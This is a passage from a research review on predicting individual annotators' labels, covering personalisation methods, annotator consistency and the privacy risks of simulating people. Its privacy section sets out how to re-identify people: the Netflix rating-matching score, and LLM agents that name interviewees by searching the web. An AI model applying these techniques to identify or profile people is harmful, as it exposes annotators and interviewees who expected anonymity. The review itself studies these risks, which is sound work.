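Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues (2021), in *Controversy and Conformity*, tested this on people who were absent from the training data. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that crowdworkers had labelled as aggressive or not. For each person, they set aside between 1 and 20 labels as evidence and predicted the person's labels on other comments. They turned the evidence into numbers in three ways:

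- Conformity records how often the person agreed with the majority, with separate figures for aggressive comments, harmless comments and all comments.
- The class-based method makes one text vector from the comments the person called aggressive and another from those they called harmless.
- The annotation-based method lists every labelled comment separately, with its text vector, the person's label and how other people labelled it.

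A classifier receives these numbers alongside the new comment. Because the numbers come from a calculation, a new person needs no further training.

With four labels per person, the class-based method raised the F1 score for the aggressive label by 7.3 points over a model that saw only the text, and conformity raised it by 5.7. The annotation-based method did best overall, gaining more than 10 points with 18 labels. Conformity was the best of the three when people had given only one to three labels, but it improved very little beyond 15. Personalisation helped most where people disagreed. On the most disputed tenth of the test comments, the annotation-based method scored 44.0 and the text-only model 21.3.

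The classifier was logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of its inputs. The person's numbers can therefore only make the model stricter or more lenient overall, as in Mokhberian and colleagues' AART. The experiment is good evidence that a handful of labels can be enough to tell how strict someone is, but it can't show whether they are also enough to tell what the person is strict about.

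The researchers also excluded anyone who had labelled fewer than 100 training comments or had called none of the evidence comments aggressive. This left 2,450 of 4,053 people, so the results may not hold for occasional annotators or very lenient ones.

### Training on a few people and adapting to the rest

In *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024) start with a small group of annotators who label everything. From these labels, a model with a shared text encoder learns the task and some of the ways people differ. Each new person then labels between 16 and 128 items, and the researchers train the model further on those labels.

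One dataset has 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit, which six people labelled for hate speech. The other has 2,000 Reddit posts, which 24 students at a private US university labelled for moral content. The table gives the average F1 over all annotators, initial and new, with the smaller version of RoBERTa as the encoder. The initial group had three people for hate speech and six for moral content. The baseline is a model with separate heads, trained on everyone's labels.

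| Task and choice of items | Baseline | 16 labels | 32 labels | 64 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, random | 0.431 | 0.422 | 0.428 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Hate speech, most disputed | 0.431 | 0.421 | 0.423 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| Hate speech, half hateful | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.471 |
| Moral content, random | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Moral content, half moral | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.781 |

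Golazizian and colleagues report a gain of four points on hate speech with half the annotation budget, and of two points on moral content with a quarter of it. These budgets count only the initial group's labels. Counting the 128 labels from each new person as well raises them to about 56% and 30%, so the savings are still large.

The gain on hate speech is harder to achieve in practice. It comes from samples in which the new person called half the tweets hateful, and nobody can choose such a sample before the person has labelled the tweets. The researchers describe this method as an oracle. The average annotator called only 13% of the tweets hateful, so finding 64 hateful ones would take about 500 labels and bring the real budget to more than 70%. Using 128 random tweets per new person is still useful, because the model then matches the baseline with about half the labels. It scored 0.439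 and the baseline scored 0.431, a difference within the variation between training runs.

The moral-content scores barely change between 16 and 128 labels. Either the first 16 labels contain most of what the model can learn about a person, or the scores depend almost entirely on the initial group's labels. A score for new people with zero labels would settle which, but Golazizian and colleagues don't report one. Individual learning would also be hard to see in these scores. Annotators called 64% of the posts moral, so if F1 refers to that label, a model that always answered "moral" could score as much as 0.78.

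The shared training matters, though. Without it, a fresh model trained on 16 random labels from each person had an F1 score 23 points lower on hate speech and 12 points lower on moral content. Adaptation also made performance more even across annotators. On hate speech, with half the budget, the standard deviation of F1 between people was 0.168 for the baseline and 0.093 for the model adapted on half-hateful samples.

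*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* points out that training a whole model, or even a small add-on, for each new person takes a lot of computing resources as the number of people grows. Freezing the model and training only the new person's vector takes less. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), a study of emotion recognition in speech, describes earlier work in which this kind of adaptation worked for new annotators of the same collection of recordings. The study itself attempts the harder task of predicting the judgments of individual annotators of a different collection without any further training.

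Another option is to match newcomers to existing types of annotator, as Sorensen and colleagues did with value profiles. *L2CU* (2026) finds a few typical labelling patterns in the training data and trains a model for each. A new user gets the model for the pattern that fits them best. The method finds these patterns using the same number of labels per category from each annotator, and it excludes anyone with too few in any category. That would be a problem for rare labels such as "hateful". *L2CU* also treats the patterns as kinds of error, so it suits tasks with a correct answer better than judgments of offensiveness.

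### Choosing which items to ask about

A model learns nothing about a new annotator from items that everybody labels the same way. All six annotators of the Brexit data agreed that a tweet defending foreigners who want to come to the UK was not hateful, and a seventh person would very probably agree too. The six annotators split three to three over whether another tweet was hateful. It claimed that "Mentally Ill Globalists" wanted to make the world safe for radical Islam. A new person's label for that tweet would show which three they resemble, at least on this tweet.

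Kanclerz and colleagues measure this property with a controversy score. If a share p of annotators called a text aggressive, its controversy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. One Wikipedia comment with a score of 1 asked, "Do they give out admin rights in cornflake packets now?" Five people found the comment aggressive and five did not.

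Labels on a few random items often reveal little about an annotator. People called only 18% of the Wikipedia comments aggressive, so a typical annotator who labels four random comments has about a 45% chance of calling none of them aggressive. That chance falls to about 6% if each of the four is a comment that half of people call aggressive.

A follow-up study, *PALS* (Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues, 2023), compared having each person label the most controversial texts with having them label random ones, up to 14 labels per person. It again used a simple model that learns each person's general strictness. The scores are F1 for the aggressive, toxic or unhealthy label, multiplied by 100.

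| Dataset and choice of texts | 1 label | 2 labels | 4 labels | 8 labels | 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression, controversial | 58.3 | 60.3 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| Aggression, random | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
| Toxicity, controversial | 57.5 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Toxicity, random | 56.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Unhealthy Conversations, controversial | 19.8 | 21.8 | 27.8 | 33.0 | 35.0 |
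| Unhealthy Conversations, random | 14.2 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 27.3 |

On aggression and toxicity, a person's labels for four controversial texts improved predictions more than labels for 14 random ones. Most of the improvement on aggression came from the first five labels, while scores on Unhealthy Conversations kept rising until about the twelfth. The researchers tried more than 20 ways of choosing texts and published only the five best, so some of those methods may have done well by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the success of choosing controversial texts, because that method had already worked in the 2021 study.

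The large gain on Unhealthy Conversations is less certain. The researchers also ranked texts by the share of annotators who disagreed with the most common label. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the same ranking as controversy, apart from ties, and the two methods did about equally well on aggression. But on Unhealthy Conversations, ranking by disagreement scored only 22.2 after 14 labels, worse than random choice. That dataset has eight labels per text, so the result may depend on how researchers combine them into one ranking.

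Golazizian and colleagues found less benefit from disputed items, which did slightly better than random ones on hate speech with 64 or 128 labels and no better with fewer. One likely reason is that they measured disagreement among the initial annotators, and three people can only be unanimous or split two to one. The Wikipedia comments, by contrast, had more than ten labels each on average. Choosing good questions for newcomers therefore requires a set of items that many other people have already labelled.

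Even an accurate controversy score can favour the wrong items. Some texts divide people because they are confusing, and the same person might answer differently the next day. In the formula for Dana's strictness, such texts have a large s, so her answers to them are weak evidence of how strict she is. A better score would also reflect how much people's answers to an item help predict their answers to other items.

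Other items mainly reveal something the researchers already know. The Brexit annotators were three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three researchers with Western backgrounds. A tweet complaining about a Muslim mayor of London split them three to three, apparently with the immigrants giving one answer and the researchers the other. The tweet about globalists also split them three to three, but members of both groups gave each answer. Although the two tweets have the same controversy score, only the one about globalists is likely to add information if the model already has a newcomer's background.

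Choosing comments by how controversial they are also ignores the person's earlier answers. Comments 1 and 2 in the invented example both separate Ruth from Dana, but both contain swearing, so once Dana has rated comment 1, her rating of comment 2 adds little. Comment 3, the polite stereotype, would be a better second question because her answer would show that she isn't strict about everything.

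## Does a label history reveal a person's values or only how they use the scale?

A model can predict Dana's labels well without learning what she objects to. Some annotators give low ratings to everything, some never use the ends of the scale, and some barely read the items and keep clicking the same answer. Past labels reflect these habits as well as values, so a model that learned only the habits would still beat a text-only baseline. Annotator vectors, in-context examples and value profiles may also capture habits rather than values, because all of them come from labels.

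### Four parts of a rating

Suppose a large group of annotators rates comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5, with an overall average of 3. Let q be the group's average for one comment. We can then split a single annotator's rating of that comment into parts:

rating = 3 + shift + stretch × (q − 3) + content response + noise

- The shift is the same for every comment. It is positive for strict annotators and negative for lenient ones.
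- The stretch is below 1 for someone who stays near the middle of the scale and above 1 for someone who favours the extremes.
- The content response depends on what the comment contains, such as the extra points Dana gives for swearing.
- The noise is whatever would change if the same person rated the same comment again.

Martin, another invented annotator, has a shift of −1 and a stretch of 0.8. Half of the comments contain swearing. He adds 0.4 points to those and subtracts 0.4 from the rest. His noise has a variance of 0.5. For a comment with swearing and a group average of 4, the formula gives 3 − 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 3.2 before noise.

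Suppose the group averages have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to swearing. A model given every group average but no information about Martin has an expected squared error of 1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.5 = 1.70. Each of his tendencies added to the model removes one term from this sum.

| What the model has learned about Martin | Average squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 | 1.30 |
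| Shift | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Shift and stretch | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Shift, stretch and content response | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The shift accounts for 83% of the squared error that a label history can remove (1.00 of 1.20 points). Researchers who compared only the top and bottom rows would report that past labels cut the typical error by 46%, and a reader might conclude that the model has learned Martin's views.

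A shift in ratings can reflect values. Martin may tolerate more than others, or he may find the comments just as offensive but save 4 and 5 for threats. His labels would be the same either way. Sorensen and colleagues' two groups of DICES-990 annotators differed mainly in overall sensitivity, which could have either explanation. Asking annotators a different question, such as whether a moderator should delete the comment, could help distinguish the two explanations.

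### Controls for scale use

A researcher can isolate the content response with some simple controls:

1. Take the text-only prediction and add the annotator's average deviation from it in their past labels. A method has to beat this baseline to show that it learned more than a shift.
2. Fit a straight line for each annotator, which captures the stretch as well.
3. Give the model the annotator's real past labels attached to the wrong items. This preserves how often they use each rating. If the predictions are just as good, the model is ignoring which texts received which labels. If they get worse, the scrambled examples may simply have confused it, so the first two baselines are still necessary.
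4. Check whether the model puts pairs of comments in the same order as the annotator did, and does so more often than the text-only model. Neither a shift nor a stretch changes the order.

Few of the experiments on individual annotators include such controls. Leonardelli and colleagues kept the baselines in the LeWiDi-2025 competition simple so as not to discourage entrants. Neither baseline uses the annotator's own average, so we can't tell how much of the winning systems' advantage came from modelling each annotator's tendency to rate high or low.

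Deng and colleagues' label average is close to the control needed to isolate scale use, because it records how often a person used each label but not for which texts. On the five larger datasets in their benchmark, it achieved about 60% to 100% of the largest gain from any of their annotator vectors. Much of what those models learned could therefore have been how each person uses the scale. These percentages may somewhat overstate the role of scale use, because an average over dozens of labels is nearly unique to one person, and the model could also have used it to identify them.

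Survey data provides evidence that people's answers depend on what a question asks, not only on how they use the scale. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, choosing the most relevant past answers improved predictions. The questions offered different sets of answers, so knowing that someone tends to choose one end of the scale would have helped little.

### Why a dissenter can look like a careless worker

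Statisticians were modelling individual annotators long before researchers tried to predict their opinions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers, using patient records in which several observers had noted the same fact.

Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability that they choose label k when the true label is c. According to the documentation of a software library from Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, the method repeats two steps. First, it uses the annotators' labels and current error tables to estimate the probability of each possible true label for every item. Then it re-estimates the error tables from those probabilities. Annotators who often contradict the inferred truth get high error rates, so their labels count for less in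 the next round.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a later model, MACE, which targets crowdworkers who click quickly to maximise their pay. It assumes that each item has one true label, which the annotator copies with probability θ. Otherwise the annotator is "spamming", and picks each label with a personal probability that is the same for every item.

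Suppose Ruth marks 100 comments, none with swearing, as offensive or not. The other annotators consider 20 of them offensive and 80 inoffensive. Ruth agrees about the 20, but she also marks 20 politely worded stereotypes among the 80 as offensive. Let s be the probability that she chooses "offensive" when spamming. MACE then has to satisfy

(1 − θ) × s = 20/80 = 0.25 for the inoffensive comments

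θ + (1 − θ) × s = 20/20 = 1 for the offensive ones

If we ignore the model's prior assumptions, the solution is θ = 0.75 and s = 1. In MACE's terms, this means that Ruth ignores a quarter of the comments and clicks "offensive" on all of those. Somebody who really did that would get the same estimate. Dawid and Skene's method would likewise give Ruth a 25% error rate on inoffensive comments. Neither method uses the text, so neither can detect that all 20 of the comments she got "wrong" are stereotypes.

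This approach is reasonable for tasks with correct answers. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on word meanings, entailment and the order of events, using answers supplied by experts. Its estimates of trustworthiness correlated with annotators' true accuracy at 0.90 or higher on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other annotators. Using the same model on judgments of offensiveness causes problems.

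*NUTMEG* (2025) gives each group of annotators its own true label for every item instead of assuming a single truth. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens tested it on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels on each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed about more items, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's opinion, while NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of the annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

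The simulation favoured NUTMEG because it shared the method's assumption that all members of a group hold one opinion. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that opinions vary more within real groups. If the groups were demographic, Ruth and Dana would be in the same one, and at least one of them would again look careless. The researchers suggest that groups could instead be formed from labelling behaviour.

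### How often people repeat their own labels

Asking the same person to label the same items again is a more direct way to separate dissent from carelessness. If Ruth marks the same 20 stereotypes as offensive a month later, her answers weren't random clicks. Researchers rarely check this. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a study led by Gavin Abercrombie, found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive reported such repeated labels.

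In the same study, 16 people labelled 50 items on each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. In a separate experiment, reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 speakers of German and English judge whether 96 texts were hateful and then repeat the task after two to eight weeks.

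| Task | Same person, asked twice | Two different people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 74.5% | 64.2% | 10.3 |
| Offensive or not | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |

People agreed with themselves only 4 to 14 percentage points more often than they agreed with others. *Consistency is Key* deliberately used items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary items. The hate-speech texts were not chosen this way.

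Individuals also differed widely in the hate-speech experiment, where the most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent repeated 20%. The question was yes-or-no, so the person at 20% reversed most of their answers. Random answers would have matched about half the time. The researchers had shuffled the order of the two options, so this person may have misread them.

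High self-agreement doesn't prove that someone has consistent values either. A person who calls nearly everything hateful will repeat most of their labels whatever their reasons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the person's self-agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often they use each label. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.49 for the hate-speech labels.

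*Consistency is Key* also tried to use repeated labels to explain disagreement. An item should be subjective if people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if they don't repeat their own answers either. By this rule, 14.5% of the items were subjective and 36.5% ambiguous. But when two researchers read the items and judged which were subjective and which ambiguous, their judgments were not significantly related to the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the mismatch may reflect the difficulty of recognising ambiguity as much as a problem with the rule.

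### The limit on accuracy

Inconsistency limits how well any model can predict a person, but the limit isn't the rate of self-agreement. Suppose an annotator has a fixed probability of calling each text hateful, and let m be the probability of their more likely answer. The best model always predicts that answer and is right with probability m. The annotator gives the same answer twice with probability

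m² + (1 − m)²

If an annotator chooses their more likely label with the same probability m for every text, self-agreement of 74.5% implies m = 0.85, because 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The best model would then be right 85% of the time. If the annotator is instead certain about 49% of the texts and chooses at random between the two labels for the other 51%, self-agreement is still 74.5%, but the best model would be right only 74.5% of the time. The highest possible accuracy for these annotators is between 74.5% and 85%, provided their opinions didn't change between the two rounds.

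The same calculation shows that personalisation may improve predictions only a little. Two different people agreed on 64.2% of the hate-speech labels, so a model that always predicted the majority's answer would be right between 64.2% and 76.6% of the time. If both upper figures apply, perfect knowledge of every annotator would add about eight percentage points to that model's accuracy.

A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than their own earlier answers do, because those earlier answers are noisy too. Normalised accuracy, which Park and colleagues used for their interview-based simulations, could therefore exceed 100% in principle. This makes self-consistency a potentially misleading benchmark. For example, the difference between Martin's two ratings of the same comment has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00, so predicting his new rating from his old one gives an average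 squared error of 1.00. A model that has learned his shift, but not that he minds swearing, has a lower error of 0.70.

### Labels with explanations

Annotators' written reasons might reveal more about how they judge than their labels alone. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, published in May 2026, tests this on the inference and paraphrase datasets from LeWiDi-2025, in which four annotators explained each of their labels.

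On the inference data, one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another chose "contradiction" more often. Their explanations also differed in length and in their use of quotations and words like "might". To check whether these differences came from the annotators, the researchers shuffled the names among each item's four explanations 5,000 times. The real differences were much larger than those found after shuffling.

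A single explanation said little about who wrote it. A classifier that received a vector of the item, label and explanation picked the right annotator 41.9% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. Most of such a vector reflects the item's subject, which is the same for all four people. The researchers therefore made one vector for the item and another for the label and explanation, both of length 1, and removed the part of the response that pointed in the item's direction:

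response − (response · item) × item

This raised accuracy to 56.5%. They then averaged the vectors of many annotations by the same person, which tended to cancel out whatever remained of the individual items. In this test, accuracy rose from 57.3% with one annotation to 96.4% with 50.

The result is good evidence of stable individual patterns, but not of values. The vectors included the labels, so part of the pattern is how often each person used each label. Writing style also contributes, although the annotators remained almost perfectly recognisable after the researchers removed whatever they could predict from measurable features of style. Some of the rest may come from different readings of the task. Two annotators can notice the same overlap between two sentences, and one may accept it as entailment while the other requires support for every detail. Both are responding to the content,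 but they disagree about what "entails" means, which doesn't show that they have different values.

The study then trained models to imitate each annotator, first by fine-tuning a separate add-on for each person and then by applying cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO). CAPO takes two people's responses to the same item and trains the model to make the target annotator's response more probable relative to the other person's. The two responses have the same label in the inference data, and their scores differ by at most one point in the paraphrase data. Learning how often the annotator uses each label therefore helps the model little, and it has to learn how the annotator explains their labels.

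The table gives results for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. For the last two columns, another language model compared the generated response with the four annotators' real responses and picked the closest match. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Method | Correct label, inference | Correct score, paraphrase | Recognised, inference | Recognised, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
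| No history | 47.2% | 29.2% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Profile | 49.2% | 27.8% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| 50 past examples | 53.5% | 40.7% | 26.5% | 46.3% |
| Profile and examples | 54.5% | 41.5% | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning and CAPO | 62.7% | 45.5% | 32.8% | 56.0% |

CAPO made the responses more recognisable but hardly changed how often the label was right. The pattern was similar with a small Llama model. So a model can sound more like a particular annotator without predicting that annotator's decisions any better. The large improvement from fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning also teaches the task, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that learned only the task and each person's label frequencies.

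### Other tasks and later dates

If a label history reveals something lasting about a person, it should also help predict their labels on another task or in another month. The study of explanations doesn't test this, and its researchers don't assume that the patterns they found would carry over to other subjects.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader annotated each myth three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable (kappas from 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (0.17 to 0.29), even though the reader had designed the labelling scheme.

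Some of this instability had a pattern. In two of the myths, the reader assigned much the same sequence of functions each time but often started them one step earlier or later. A score that compares labels position by position counts such a shift as disagreement, so a reader can score low on self-agreement even when their reading is consistent.

Shvets also tested whether the order of functions in two myths predicted the order in the third. For the human reader, using the order improved predictions by only 0.04 bits per step on average compared with using only how common each function was, and the improvement was statistically significant for just one myth. The same test on repeated annotations by Claude Opus 4.8 gave 0.44 bits. This is weak evidence that a person's habits of interpretation depend on the text, since it comes from one reader and a task very different from judging rude comments.

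*Consistency is Key* describes two earlier studies in which people became less consistent as the time between labeling rounds grew. The hate-speech experiment found no further decline between two and eight weeks, but it had few data points. These studies measure whether people repeat their labels for the same items, so they don't show how quickly an old label history becomes less useful for predicting new labels.

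The four-part split suggests how to test transfer between tasks. A shift or stretch could carry over to any task with a similar scale, whereas a content response should carry over only to items with similar content. Dana's star ratings of films might show that she avoids the extremes, but they wouldn't show that she dislikes swearing. If her film ratings improved predictions of her offensiveness ratings, the likely reason would be how she uses the scale.

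A more informative test would keep the subject the same and change the scale. Researchers could ask an annotator which of two comments they would rather see removed, then use those choices to predict their ratings from 1 to 5. The choices don't show whether the annotator tends to rate high or low, so any improvement in prediction would have to come from what the annotator objects to. *Consistency is Key* had 16 annotators label four different tasks twice, which is a useful design for studying whether habits on one task predict habits on another, but the sample is too small to show this.

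## What are the privacy risks of simulating a particular person?

Suppose a dataset lists Dana's labels under the code "Annotator 72", along with her age, race, gender and education. Somebody could work out from these details that Annotator 72 is Dana. They could also infer traits she never disclosed, such as her politics, or predict her opinions on subjects nobody asked her about. A company could also simulate her without her consent instead of asking her.

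Preventing one of these harms doesn't necessarily prevent the others. A company can replace Dana with a simulation without learning her name. A crowdsourcing platform that pays her already knows her name, so removing it from the dataset doesn't stop the platform from guessing her politics from her labels.

### Identifying an annotator from categories or ratings

Removing a name doesn't protect someone's privacy if the remaining details are distinctive. Grace, the invented Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree, is the only person in her dataset with that combination, so a model can use it as an ID. A colleague who knows that Grace took part could also use it to find her entry and read everything in it. A stranger would find this harder, because many other Americans fit the description. But Orlikowski and colleagues note that many of the unique combinations in their datasets also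 seem to be rare in the general population. More precise details narrow the search quickly. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

An annotator's entry could contain sensitive information, such as the LGBTQ status and political affiliation that Kumar and colleagues recorded for their toxicity data. According to Kamruzzaman and colleagues, a widely used sentiment dataset records income, employment and living situation.

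Ratings can identify someone even without demographic details. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed this with about 100 million dated film ratings from 480,189 subscribers, which Netflix had published without names for a competition. Each subscriber had rated only a small share of the films, so hardly any two records were alike. An attacker who knows a few of someone's ratings can give every record a score:

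score = sum over the known films of (weight × closeness of the rating and date)

Each film's weight is 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it), so an obscure film counts for more than a popular one. The method accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, and otherwise reports no match.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also matched some records to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database and uncovered the reviewers' apparent political preferences. Adding a little noise to published ratings gives little protection because the method tolerates errors, and adding a lot makes the ratings useless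 for research.

Annotation data can be even sparser. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, each person rated 20 of 107,620 comments, and each comment has five ratings. Suppose Dana tells a friend about two comments she rated. If the researchers assigned comments at random, the chance that any of the four other people who rated the first comment also rated the second is about 4 × 19 / 107,619, or 1 in 1,400. The friend could then almost certainly find her record without knowing how she rated either comment. If the researchers assigned comments in fixed batches, up to five records would match both comments.

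In DICES-350, everyone judged all 350 conversations, so an attacker would have to know Dana's actual labels. If two annotators agree with probability a, the expected number of other people who match m of her labels is

(number of annotators − 1) × aᵐ

With 104 annotators who agree two thirds of the time, this falls below 0.05 after 19 labels. The formula assumes that agreement on one conversation is unrelated to agreement on the next, so separating annotators with similar tendencies would take more labels.

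The attacker also needs a second source of information about the person. Many people review films in public, but few publish the labels they gave in a paid task. The crowdsourcing platform's records or another dataset that uses the same worker codes are more plausible sources.

Language models can match people from looser evidence, such as comments about films. Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who had discussed films in both a general forum and a specialised one, and turned each user's comments into two lists of film reviews, one for each forum. Language models then tried to find each person's second list among 9,781 candidates. At a confidence threshold where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the models found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both forums and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A longer label history, which usually improves predictions,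 therefore probably also makes an annotator easier to identify.

### Identifying people from interviews and posts

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 AI-conducted interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to find 24 scientists who mentioned published work. Another model then searched the web for the publications and found the right one for six of the 24, including some single-author theses. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

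Lermen and colleagues tried a similar attack on 33 of the scientists. They also tested an attack on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and had it search the web.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews but had no list of participants' identities to check the results against. So they also created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones.

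| Study | Material | Matches | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | 6 | Compared the interviews with publications |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | 9 | Judged the matches by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 | Used the links they had removed |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews | 43 | Verified the matches in several rounds |
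| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47% to 48% for the five best systems | Knew the identities |

The highest rates probably overstate the risk to an ordinary annotator, because the people behind the synthetic interviews all had public pages about themselves and the Hacker News users had not tried to hide who they were. The 43 matches among the real interviews, or 3.4%, are closer to a minimum, because the researchers counted only matches they could verify.

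An attacker can also discard low-confidence guesses. Of the names that the six strongest search-enabled systems gave with high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. Even without web search, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the synthetic interviewees.

Wen and Li tested several defences. After they masked named entities, such as people and organisations, at least one system could still identify 85.3% of a sample of interviewees who had been identifiable before. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average identification accuracy, but it would also give a simulation false information about the person. Instructing the model to protect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where the model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. An attacker could also leave the instruction out.

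The interviews that Park and colleagues used for their simulations could expose much more, because they are about eight times as long as the synthetic ones and cover childhood and family as well as work. Even an interview about work alone can cause harm. Li notes that some scientists criticised colleagues, admitted to a lack of technical confidence or described uses of AI that may have broken their institutions' rules. The risk can also grow after an interview is published, because a project that matches nothing online today may become easy to find when the scientist's paper on it comes out.

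### Inferring traits that the person did not disclose

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes from text, and that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent this. A more recent study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), extends such tests to religion, income and voting preference, using data from 212 people in India who shared their search and video histories. The researchers also recorded caste but excluded it from the experiments, partly because a successful test could help to legitimise caste profiling. The group had 174 men and 38 women, so always guessing "man" would be right 82% of the time, and results from such a group need to be compared with baselines like this one.

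Traits can also be inferred from ratings alone. In the usual method, which *RAID* (2025) describes for recommender systems, an attacker trains a classifier on data from people who have disclosed a trait, then applies it to people who haven't. Earlier researchers used this method to predict gender from film ratings. Annotation datasets that record both labels and demographics could supply the training data for a similar attack on annotators.

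The better a trait predicts a label, the more the label reveals about the trait. In information theory, an answer carries exactly as much information about someone's ideology as their ideology carries about the answer. Sorensen and colleagues found that ideology helped to predict answers in OpinionQA, while demographics hardly helped with toxicity labels. These results suggest that a political opinion reveals far more about a person's background than a toxicity rating does, although the trained models may have missed some relations. The groups that the researchers formed from value profiles in OpinionQA also matched people's politics, even though the procedure was not given anyone's ideology.

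*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also reports mostly small associations between annotators' demographics and their labels, this time for social-media posts about US elections. The strongest association, between ideology and labelling a post as speculation, was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

Many labels reveal more about an annotator's group than one label does, but there may be a limit. In the earlier example, two equally large groups have average ratings of 2.6 and 3.4, with a variance of 1.44 within each. If ratings follow a bell curve, guessing someone's group from one rating is right 63% of the time. If half of the variance within groups comes from stable differences in strictness and half from variation between comments, twenty ratings raise that figure only to 68%. Further ratings hardly help, because a strict member of the lenient group still looks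 like a member of the strict group. Labels on other kinds of content could reveal more if the groups also differ there.

### Opinions the person never gave

A language model can produce an answer for Dana on any subject, whether or not it has relevant evidence. The answer is most likely to be accurate when the question is similar to those she has already labeled. For example, her ratings of comments about immigrants may be good evidence of how she would rate another such comment. Peng and colleagues' digital twins predicted individual differences poorly on new subjects, even with hundreds of past answers.

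Wrong predictions can also harm people. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 predicted the opposite of one person's view of the Black Lives Matter movement. An employer who saw such a prediction would have no way to tell it was wrong, and the person might never learn it existed.

The fourth harm, replacement without consent, can occur even when the predictions are accurate and nobody knows the annotator's name. Gordon and colleagues' software fills its juries with simulations of real annotators. Someone who was paid to rate about 20 comments can have a simulated vote cast for them on any number of new ones, including votes for a moderation policy they would oppose. They also lose the chance to be paid for those judgments or to change their mind. Fleisig and colleagues argue that such models are no substitute for including minority groups in data collection. They suggest using the predictions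 to find texts on which a community's members should be consulted.

### What each kind of input exposes

| Information in the model or prompt | Could it identify the person? | What a reader learns directly | Correction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic categories | Yes, if the combination is rare | The traits the person disclosed | Easy to change in a prompt |
| Annotator ID or learned vector | Usually only with the original labels or the platform's records | Very little without the model | May require retraining |
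| Past labels in the prompt | Yes, through the items and ratings | Every judgment in the prompt | Easy to delete from the prompt |
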